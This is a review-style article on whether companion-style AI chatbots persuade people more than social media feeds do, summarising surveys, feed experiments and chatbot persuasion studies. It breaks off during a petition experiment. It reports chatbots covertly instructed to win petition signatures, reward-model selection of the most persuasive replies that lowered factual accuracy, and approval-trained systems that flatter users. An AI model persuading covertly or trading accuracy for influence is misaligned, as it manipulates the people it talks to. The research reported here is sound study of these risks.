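# The persuasive power of companion-style AI compared with social media, and why it is hard to regulate

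## Companion-style AI and how persuasion is measured

Companion-style AI, also called relational AI, is artificial intelligence that behaves as a friend, partner or confidant over repeated conversations. A large language model, which is software that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation, writes the replies. Some of these systems are companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, which firms design and sell for this purpose. Others are general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people mostly use for work and search but sometimes turn to for company. Researchers and lawmakers are asking whether these systems change what people think and do, and whether they do so more than social media.

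A product's label is a poor guide to whether an AI acts as a companion. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) defines an AI companion as one that prompts users to engage in an emotionally meaningful way, often with a good deal of personalisation. *Digital Companionship* (2025) describes companionship among heavy users of ChatGPT as well as Replika. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) define the behaviour itself, which they call relationship-seeking. It combines human-like cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, with actions that build a bond, such as gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for this behaviour on a ten-point scale, and the scores rose by about 0.95 points a year, so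 ordinary models have been becoming more like companions.

On social media, other people and advertisers write the posts, and a recommender system selects and orders them for each user, typically by predicting what the user will click, watch or share. The posts exist before the user opens the app, and thousands of others may read the same ones. A post also does not change in response to a reader's objections. A chatbot composes each reply on the spot from what the user has just written, the operator's hidden instructions (the system prompt) and, in many products, notes on earlier conversations. In an opinion piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Louis Rosenberg, a virtual-reality and AI entrepreneur, compared chatbots to salespeople. A good salesperson notices a customer's hesitation and adjusts his arguments.

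In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give three reasons for caution about conversational AI. The system can adjust its approach in response to the user's answers. Long conversations can shift a user's views in steps too small to notice. And people can review only a tiny fraction of the conversations. The paper is conceptual and does not measure harm.

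### How many people use AI for company

The most useful British figures come from a survey that Kirk and colleagues ran in 2025, before their experiment began. They recruited 2,028 participants online to match the UK census on age, gender and race, and 33% of them had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Kirk and colleagues also report that 5% had used a dedicated companion and 68% a general-purpose assistant. The 68% cannot be a share of all participants, since only 33% reported any such use. The UK government's AI Security Institute published the same survey, and according to a chart caption in its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the product shares cover only participants who reported some companionship use, each of whom could tick several products. The 5% and the 68% are therefore most likely shares of the 33%.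 On that reading, fewer than 2% of the whole sample had used a companion app for company, and about 22% had used a general-purpose assistant. Regular use was rarer, with 8% of all participants turning to AI for emotional purposes weekly and 4% daily.

A later survey reports a much higher figure for companion use. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 20.2% had used an AI companion at least once. The gap is partly due to wording, since they asked about any use ever, while Kirk and colleagues asked about use for company within a year. Nearly a third of the companion users had tried one only once or twice, and about 9% of the whole sample used one at least weekly. Enock and Margetts also warn that their online panel is more comfortable with technology than the public; 93% of the panel had used a chatbot of some kind,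 compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC.

American figures point the same way. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 27% of US adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with AI systems, and a third of that group, or about 9% of adults online, consider the AI a friend. The surveys differ on companion apps but show that a sizeable minority uses AI for company, and Kirk and colleagues' figures suggest that most of this use happens on products sold for other purposes. A study or law that covers only companion apps may therefore miss most of it.

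### Persuasion, manipulation, opinions and actions

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does through communication. El-Sayed and colleagues divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. Deception, which means planting a false belief, is one form of manipulation, but someone can also manipulate a friend without lying, for example by playing on their guilt.

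Rational persuasion and manipulation are distinct in theory but hard to separate in practice, because one conversation can contain both. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and, in the same session, shames the client about his body. A companion could likewise give accurate reasons for seeing a doctor and add that it will be hurt if the user does not go. Honest persuasion can also lead to a bad result. In another of their examples, a person receives sound advice to feed a child a nutritious meal, but the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

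Most persuasion experiments measure how much people's views change. A change of the same size may come from good evidence, false claims or emotional pressure, so researchers have to examine the conversation as well as the result to show manipulation.

A chatbot's effect on opinions also can't be taken as evidence of its effect on actions. Researchers can ask people how strongly they support a petition, or count how many sign it. Asking is easier, but it records only what people are willing to report, often minutes after the conversation. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They found no correlation between the two effects, and the chatbot set-ups that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most.

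### Why a companion might outdo a feed

The idea that a relationship adds influence is older than ChatGPT. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an online essay from the time of the earlier model GPT-3, argues that persuaders have little personal time to give each target. A canvasser has a few minutes with each person, compared with a spouse's years, and the essay's guess is that friends and partners shape people's views far more than campaigns do. An AI system that supplied hours of personal attention could therefore have a large effect without superhuman skill in argument.

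The essay turns this into a nearly testable prediction. If someone builds a persona for one particular person, who then talks to it freely for some months, the author gives an even chance that the person will form an emotional bond with the persona, which will then sway their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would. Unlike with a human partner, whoever controls the persona also controls its opinions. The author gave a 30% chance that such a companion would become feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and described the essay's probabilities as "very made-up numbers".

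Four features of a relationship could produce the extra influence: trust, self-disclosure, memory and repetition. In a survey by Enock and Margetts, 63% of people trusted information about elections from chatbots at least somewhat. Chatbots ranked above social media on every topic the survey covered and below friends and family on every topic except climate change, so a chatbot might gain trust by coming to seem like a friend. But trusting a chatbot's facts is different from trusting a companion's advice, and only 38% expressed any trust in chatbots for information about personal relationships.

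Self-disclosure helps a persuader more directly. A user may tell a companion why they are wary of a vaccine, and the companion can then address that reason, whereas a feed has to infer it from clicks. With memory, the companion can also use what it has learned in the next conversation. Rosenberg feared "persuasion profiles" that would record whether facts, emotional appeals or insecurities work best on a given user. Repetition matters because opinions tend to drift back after someone has been persuaded. As *Risks from AI persuasion* points out, a persuader does not need to change someone's mind permanently in one conversation if the person keeps returning before the effect wears off.

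The hypothesis is that a conversation persuades people more than a feed does, and that a relationship makes the conversation more persuasive still. Either claim could be true without the other. A chatbot can answer objections in its first conversation with a user, so its success there would support the first claim but not test the second. Testing the second means keeping the arguments the same while varying the chatbot's warmth, its memory or the number of conversations.

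A companion might also influence people in a way that such tests miss. The essay warns that firms training systems on customer approval will tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. Such a companion would harden the opinions its user already holds. An experiment that measures changes in opinion could find almost none, even though the user has become harder for anyone else to persuade.

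An early counter-argument, from the same essay, is that the effects of persuasion on existing social media were "probably overblown". It found evidence in both directions on whether social media pushes people left or right. Political canvassing in the United States appeared to do little, and only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. Studies of propaganda that did find an effect put it at around one or two percentage points of vote share, though often from just minutes of television a week. The essay also argued on evolutionary grounds that people should have some resistance to manipulation by parties they do not trust, because ancestors whom any stranger could talk into anything would have fared badly.

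The essay's answer is that this evidence concerns short contact with untrusted sources, whereas people talk to a companion over a long period and trust it. That is a fair reply, but it relies on an analogy with spouses and friends, and people may not treat software the same way. The counter-argument also makes the comparison with social media less informative, because if feeds move opinions very little, a companion could be several times as persuasive as a feed and still not be very persuasive.

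### Measuring a shift and scaling it up

To find out whether a conversation changed people's views, researchers need to know what those people would have thought without it. Comparing users with non-users can't show this. Enock and Margetts found that people who used chatbots at least weekly had more than three times the odds of trusting them on every topic, but use may build trust, or trusting people may be more likely to start using chatbots. Random assignment avoids this problem by letting chance decide who has the persuasive conversation and who joins a control group, which might chat with an AI about something neutral. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, so any later difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of the conversation. Kirk and colleagues used this method in a four-week trial that varied how warmly a chatbot behaved. Researchers can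 randomize in a survey experiment, where they assign recruits a message or conversation, or in a field experiment, where they change what people encounter while using a product in something close to ordinary life.

Studies report the difference in one of two units. The first is the percentage point, which is the difference between two percentages. If 40% of the control group and 50% of the treated group sign a petition, the effect is 10 percentage points, even though the signing rate is a quarter higher. The second is one point on a scale from 0 to 100, which many papers also call a percentage point. A shift on this scale is an average, so a 5-point shift can mean that everyone moved by 5 points, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest did not move.

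The other unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. Dividing a shift by the SD shows how large it is relative to the ordinary differences between people, which allows rough comparisons across scales. For example, if a conversation moved people 5 points on a 100-point scale of support for a policy, and the answers had an SD of 25, the effect would be 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to being more supportive than about 58% of it. If opinions were closer together, with an SD of 10, the same 5 points would be 0.5 SD. Hackenburg and colleagues give petition signing in percentage points and support for the petition in standardised units, so the larger number does not necessarily mean the larger effect.

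So far this describes only the people who had the conversation. The effect on a whole population depends on how many of them there are:

population effect = reach × effect per person reached

If one person in ten has the conversation in the invented example, the population average moves by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 SD. A feed that reached nine people in ten could produce the same average shift with an effect of about 0.022 SD on each, roughly a ninth of the companion's. This calculation assumes that people outside the conversation do not change and that those inside it respond as the experiment's participants did. Either assumption could be wrong, because users may pass on what they heard, and people who seek out a companion may be easier or harder to sway than paid volunteers.

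Reach is also easy to overstate. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that 32% of chatbot users had researched election topics with AI in the week before the UK's 2024 general election, but this was only 13% of eligible voters. Using 32% in the formula would overstate the effect on the electorate about two and a half times. Even the 13% were looking for information, while reach here includes only conversations in which the system pushes a view or a course of action. Ordinary use appears to offer few openings for that. Hackenburg and colleagues, who paid their participants to talk, suggest that the main bottleneck for anyone who wants to change behaviour with AI may be getting people into the conversation. In the invented example, people who have that conversation still shift by 0.2 SD, however small the national average.

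## What social media feeds do to political opinions

Researchers need to measure how much a feed changes people's opinions before they can say whether a companion is more persuasive. X, formerly Twitter, was a good place to measure this in 2023 because its users could choose between two feeds. The "For you" tab showed posts that the recommender system selected, including some from accounts the user did not follow. The "Following" tab showed only posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. Researchers could pay some people to stay on one tab and others to stay on the other, and then compare their opinions, without the company's help.

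Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The polling firm YouGov recruited the participants, who all used X at least several times a month. Before the trial, 76% had been on the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% on the chronological one. About half of the roughly 1,200 chronological users switched to the algorithmic feed, and about half of the 3,800 or so algorithmic users switched to the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues compared each group of switchers with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there.

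### Switching the algorithm on

People who switched the algorithm on moved to the right. At the end of the trial, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 19.6% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed, a difference of 5.5 percentage points before rounding. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. The switchers were also 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime (0.7 to 8.7). The largest shift was on the war in Ukraine, where they were 7.4 points less likely to view President Volodymyr Zelensky positively (1.8 to 13.0).

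All three intervals exclude zero, but they are wide, so the true effect on opinions about the Trump investigations could be under one point or as much as ten. A survey with many questions is likely to turn up a few differences by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined every question on policy and current events into one index. It moved 0.12 SD in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). On a bell curve, a shift of that size would take someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55% of it.

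Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable change in party loyalty. Their measure combined partisanship with affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one, and it changed by only −0.004 SD. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues shift quickly, while political identities may need much longer than a few weeks to change.

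Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, and Democrats seem largely unaffected, but the sample is too small to compare the groups reliably. The shift in views on the Trump investigations appears to have occurred mostly among his more loyal supporters. If so, the algorithm mostly pushed people further in the direction they already leaned and won over few opponents. Switching it on also made people 5.2 points less likely to cut back their use of X (0.7 to 9.7).

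### Why switching it off changed nothing

Among people who switched the algorithm off, the same index of opinions moved 0.017 SD in the conservative direction, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. This part of the trial had three times as many participants as the other, so a small sample does not explain the missing effect. Gauthier and colleagues looked for the explanation in the accounts that people follow.

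Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, one algorithmic and one chronological. The algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed, and 27% more from political activists. It also contained about 20% more conservative posts and about 3% more liberal posts.

Some of the people who switched the algorithm on then began to follow such accounts. By the end of the trial, 11.7% of everyone who had switched it on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The increase in following political activists came entirely from conservative activists, and follows of liberal accounts did not increase.

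Once a user follows an account, its posts also appear in the chronological feed. The researchers checked what the switchers would have seen if they had gone back to the "Following" tab. The share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points (2.6 to 15.5) higher than in the feeds of people who had never left that tab.

People who had used the algorithmic feed for years before the trial had probably already followed the recommended accounts they liked best. Switching to the "Following" tab stopped new recommendations, but they still saw posts from those accounts. The data fit this explanation, since people who switched the algorithm off went on following much the same kinds of accounts as people who left it on.

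The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the shift in opinions. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed. The extra followers of conservative accounts amount to about one person in 27, which seems too few to produce a shift of five to seven points, unless people who already followed such accounts added more of them. The algorithm was also still recommending conservative posts to the switchers when they answered the final survey. Part of the shift may have come directly from those posts and might have faded once they stopped. Switching the algorithm on for some weeks and then off again for the same people would test this, but no participant in this trial went through both changes.

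Another possible explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to adjust for these differences, and the contrast between switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off remained. They could not adjust for traits they had not measured. A desire for control, for example, might lead someone both to reject the default feed and to react more strongly to it.

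### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Before the X trial, the largest experiments had found no political effect from feed algorithms. In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a series of trials around the US presidential election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that replaced the usual feeds of a random group of consenting users with chronological ones for three months. The trial covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a news item from the lead author's university.

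Changing the feed greatly altered what people saw. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. People also spent much less time on both platforms. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. The samples were large enough to detect a shift in affective polarisation of about 0.03 SD.

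Two other trials in the project changed the content of the feed more directly. One removed all reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook users, who then saw far less political news. According to Princeton SPIA, they knew less about the news afterwards but were no more or less polarised. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third in an experiment with 23,377 users. It found no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. Michael Wagner, the academic whom the project appointed to scrutinise the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had influenced the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

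The X result explains part of this record. Everyone in the 2020 chronological-feed trial already used Facebook or Instagram, where the algorithm was the default, so the researchers could only test switching it off. Switching it off had no effect on X either. The 2020 result therefore can't rule out that Facebook's algorithm had influenced users earlier, since any influence could have persisted through the accounts they followed. But this doesn't show that the algorithm had influenced them. X is an unusually political platform, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little evidence on what happens when people switch an algorithm on elsewhere. Neither trial found a change in affective polarisation, and on X this was true whether the algorithm was switched on or off. Switching Facebook's algorithm on might not have changed it either.

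The followed-accounts explanation fits the trial on like-minded sources less well. In that trial, the researchers moved down posts from friends, groups and Pages that people had already chosen, and attitudes still did not change. Iyer lists other reasons the researchers gave. Politics and news are only a small fraction of what people see on Facebook, even a large change on Facebook may be a small change in all the information a person receives, and minds are hard to change during a heated presidential election.

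If followed accounts do prolong an algorithm's influence, leaving a platform should have an effect that changing the feed does not. Gauthier and colleagues point to two trials that fit this idea. People who deactivated Facebook for a month in 2018 became less polarised, though roughly half of that drop came from a question about what news they had seen. In 2020, other academics in the Meta project paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election, and self-reported votes among those people showed slightly less support for Trump. That result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance, so it is only weak evidence for the idea.

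### Re-ranked feeds and video recommendations

Switching between a platform's own feeds changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel each other out. Researchers can now have a language model read a user's feed as it loads, pick out one kind of post and move it up or down. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025). Their browser extension looked for political posts with at least four of eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation.

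The trial had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, and the extension altered their feeds for the final seven. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts so far down that users saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. Afterwards they felt 2.11 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts, and people felt 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more reported more, but neither difference was detectable in the survey at the end. Most participants (74%) did not notice the extension affecting their experience of X.

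One expert told Science Media Centre Spain that these findings help reconcile the earlier ones, because changing how much people see from each political side often does little, while changing how much hostility they see has a measurable effect. That is plausible, but Piccardi and colleagues selected people whose feeds already contained a fair amount of politics, and ran the trial in an election season. The lower ends of both intervals are also close to zero, so the effects could be very small.

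A much longer trial found a smaller effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X simultaneously for six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants either kept the normal ranking or got one of five alternatives, all of which showed more posts that the researchers expected to be informative or to bridge political divides. Across the five combined, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news.

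Two of the five rankings had a significant effect on their own. One moved constructive posts up and insulting or outraged ones down, and reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD. The other added posts from 95 credible news outlets of varied politics and reduced it by 0.044 SD. The news ranking didn't target hostile posts, which suggests that hostility is not the only factor. However, people in that group reported worse experiences on the platforms.

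Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on desktop computers. Most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a platform that made the same change everywhere might have a larger effect. But only three of the ten outcomes they registered in advance changed significantly. Fewer than half of the participants answered the final survey, although those who dropped out did not differ detectably from those who stayed.

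Both teams express their results as years of rising polarisation in the United States, about three years for Piccardi and colleagues and two and a half for Stray and colleagues. This makes the effects sound larger than they are. The gap in warmth between the parties has grown by only about 0.6 points a year on a 100-point scale, so two and a half years of growth is 1.5 points. An effect of 0.027 SD is slightly below what the 2020 Facebook and Instagram trial could reliably detect, so the newer result is compatible with the older finding of no effect. Both suggest that changing a feed has little effect on how people feel about the other party.

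Video recommendations also appear to have little effect on political opinions, at least in the short run. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with nearly 9,000 participants, testing the idea that recommendations trap viewers in ever more partisan content. The researchers built a site that imitated YouTube and varied how partisan its suggestions were. People watched for 23 minutes on average before answering questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. Twenty-three minutes is long for a persuasion experiment but very short compared with years of watching YouTube, so the result is weak evidence about slower changes in opinion.

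### A change of ranking and an attempt to persuade

In nearly all of these experiments, both groups kept using social media, and only the order or selection of posts differed. The 0.12 SD shift on X is therefore the difference between the effects of two ways of choosing posts, among people who already used the platform often. It leaves out any effect the two feeds had in common, as well as changes in the posts themselves. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes of the Facebook and Instagram trial that ranking may change what people write, since they learn what gets attention. A trial that alters a few thousand feeds can't capture that, because the people writing the posts have no reason to adapt to it.

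Only about 21% of American adults use X, according to Pew Research Center figures that Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo cites in *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026). If the algorithm had moved all of them by 0.12 SD, the national average would have shifted by 0.21 × 0.12 = 0.025 SD. That estimate is probably too high, since Gauthier and colleagues expect weaker effects on people who use X only occasionally. But it might be too low because, as Laspra points out, journalists and politicians use X heavily and carry what they read there into other media.

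The experiment also provides no evidence that X's algorithm was designed to promote a political view. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of about 13,200 likes, compared with about 2,800 in the chronological one, as one would expect if the algorithm selects for engagement. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the shift in opinion may be a by-product of competition for attention. The activists who wrote many of the posts presumably wanted to persuade people, but they could not adapt a post to each reader.

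Deliberate attempts to change attitudes tend to have larger effects than changes to feeds, at least at first. Stray and colleagues cite a review of studies in which researchers tried, without using chatbots, to reduce hostility between the parties, usually in a single session. The average effect was 5.4 points on the 100-point scale, more than three times that of the re-ranked feeds, although the review raised serious doubts about whether such effects last.

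A chatbot can therefore be more persuasive than the feeds in these trials simply because it was told to persuade. A fairer comparison would be with a feed filled with posts arguing for the same position. Stray and colleagues came closest to building one, since they chose posts they hoped would reduce hostility.

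## One persuasive conversation: opinions, petitions and donations

Researchers have tested chatbots against rivals that argue for the same position, such as a written message or a human being.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments to include such a test, with 19 language models and 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion from 0 to 100, before and after a model tried to persuade them of one position from a politically balanced set of 707. They could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges, or nine minutes. Averaged across set-ups, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

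Some participants read a 200-word argument written by a model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's text moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them by 2.94 points more. GPT-4.5's text moved them by 6.9 points, and conversation added 3.60. The paper reports these gains as 41% and 52%. The 52% matches the published numbers, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, so the 41% may be an error. Conversation was clearly more persuasive, though the text alone had about two-thirds of its effect.

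When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. At that rate, a 9-point shift would shrink to between 3 and 4 points.

### Personal details, persuasion training and facts

A companion might be more persuasive partly because it knows its user. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a limited version of this. In some conversations, the model received the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. In others, the researchers also trained models on nine personal details, such as age, gender and party. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no single method added more than one point.

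That gain is small, but a user might tell a companion far more than nine details over several months. The unpersonalised chatbots could also answer each participant's objections as they came up. The experiment therefore measured the value of knowing some facts about a person before the conversation starts, and most of the benefit of adapting to someone may come after it starts.

Training a model to persuade made more difference. The researchers first had models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from their earlier conversations, which had no clear effect. They then built a reward model, a second AI model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. Among open models, which anyone can download and modify, this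 method added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3, or nearly a third. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that picking the best one made little difference.

With this method, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A persuader therefore doesn't need the largest models or their owners' consent. Among models trained the same way, larger ones were more persuasive, and the researchers estimate that ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be of equal size, differed by 3.5 points. OpenAI does not publish what it changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was trying to make the model more persuasive.

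The researchers also gave the models one of eight strategies. A bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced a shift of 8.34 points, and an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.60, or 27% more. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two strategies from political psychology, did worse than the bare instruction. Moral reframing means arguing from the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, the persuader listens without judging and trades personal experiences with the listener. Deep canvassing most resembles talk with a companion, so its weaker result is some evidence against the idea that an intimate style persuades. However, the models may have done it badly, and nine minutes is too short to build much trust.

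Conversations with more checkable claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between set-ups. This is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned instructions and models but did not directly control the number of claims. A chatbot that cites many figures may also sound more confident or better informed, and people may respond to that.

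### The loss of accuracy

An AI model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Of the claims, 81% were accurate, but the changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model also lowered accuracy, by about two percentage points in the open models.

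Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalisation would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be false or misleading. The average chatbot in the experiments made 5.6 such claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

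False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one Llama model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model that has to keep producing facts may turn to weaker material because it runs out of reliable ones.

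False claims don't seem to make a persuader much less effective, at least within a single conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) checked the claims that humans and AI models made while trying to persuade people. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). In a longer relationship, the user has more chances to catch errors but also more reasons to trust the source.

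A reader skimming one of these fact-filled conversations might well take it for rational persuasion. They would have to check each claim to find out how much of the evidence was sound.

### An experiment in which conversation added nothing

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no advantage for conversation. They ran two experiments in the United States in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 participants and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's opinion, or for one side if the participant had no clear opinion.

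Some participants read a single general argument, and others read one tailored to their background and views. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case. A fourth group had a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that uses questions to help people find their own reasons for change. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

The AI moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation made a detectable difference to the size of the shift. The motivational interview was often the weakest approach and had no detectable effect on views about immigration.

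The smaller samples explain part of the disagreement with the British experiments. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences between their approaches of more than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have noticed a 3-point advantage for conversation, like the one in Britain. But every effect in their study was smaller than in Britain. If conversation had again been 50% more persuasive than a text, and the text had an effect of 2.5 to 4 points, the advantage would have been only 1.25 to 2 points, close to the limit of what they could detect. Even so, their estimates show no sign of such an advantage, and in some comparisons the single message did better.

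A difference in content may explain more. Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of interaction, so they tried to keep the arguments alike. A model's summaries of the main argument each participant received overlapped heavily across the four approaches. Their conversations also lasted a few minutes at most. In the British experiments, conversations could contain much more material than a 200-word text, and GPT-4o sometimes made over 25 checkable claims in a single conversation.

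If conversation persuades mainly by delivering more facts, both results make sense. It would persuade more than a short text in Britain, where it contained more information, and about as much as one in America, where it probably did not. The motivational interview would persuade least because the researchers had told the model not to introduce new arguments. Neither team tested this explanation by comparing a conversation with a written text containing the same facts.

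The topics also differed. Most Americans have heard arguments about immigration for years, but many of the 707 British positions were probably less familiar. Argyle and colleagues also measured attitudes with fairly broad questions, such as whether the government should spend more on border security. The British participants rated the specific opinion the chatbot had argued for, and a specific opinion is probably easier to change.

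The comparison with social media depends more on the gap in persuasive effect between conversation and text than on the conversation's total effect. That gap was about 3 to 3.6 points in the British experiments and close to zero in the American ones.

### Voters in three countries

People tend to hold firm views about presidential candidates, so elections are a harder test of persuasion than little-known policies. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during three election campaigns. Waldron (2026) describes the experiments for Cornell University in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots that argued for one side or the other, and told everyone they were talking to an AI.

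More than 2,300 Americans took part in an experiment two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In experiments on the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants respectively, chatbots moved opposition voters' attitudes and voting intentions by about 10 points.

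The effects may have been smaller in the United States because voters already knew a lot about both candidates and felt strongly about them. This is only a guess, because the experiments took place in different years and political systems. Participants said how they intended to vote, and some of the change may have faded before polling day.

These experiments give more direct evidence that facts matter than a count of claims can. When Lin and colleagues prevented the chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive. They too found problems with accuracy. The claims were mostly accurate on average, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

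Waldron also describes a separate study in which chatbots reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories even when those people thought they were talking to a human expert. The arguments seem to have worked without any special faith in AI. A chatbot evidently doesn't need a trusted identity to persuade, though a companion that the user trusts might be more persuasive.

### From opinions to actions

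People can say they agree with a cause without doing anything for it. In their 2026 petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 14,779 British adults a chance to act. A chatbot talked with each participant for about seven minutes about a real campaign, for example against nuclear weapons, child poverty or the treatment of pigs on farms. It had instructions to persuade the participant to sign the campaign's petition without revealing this aim. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

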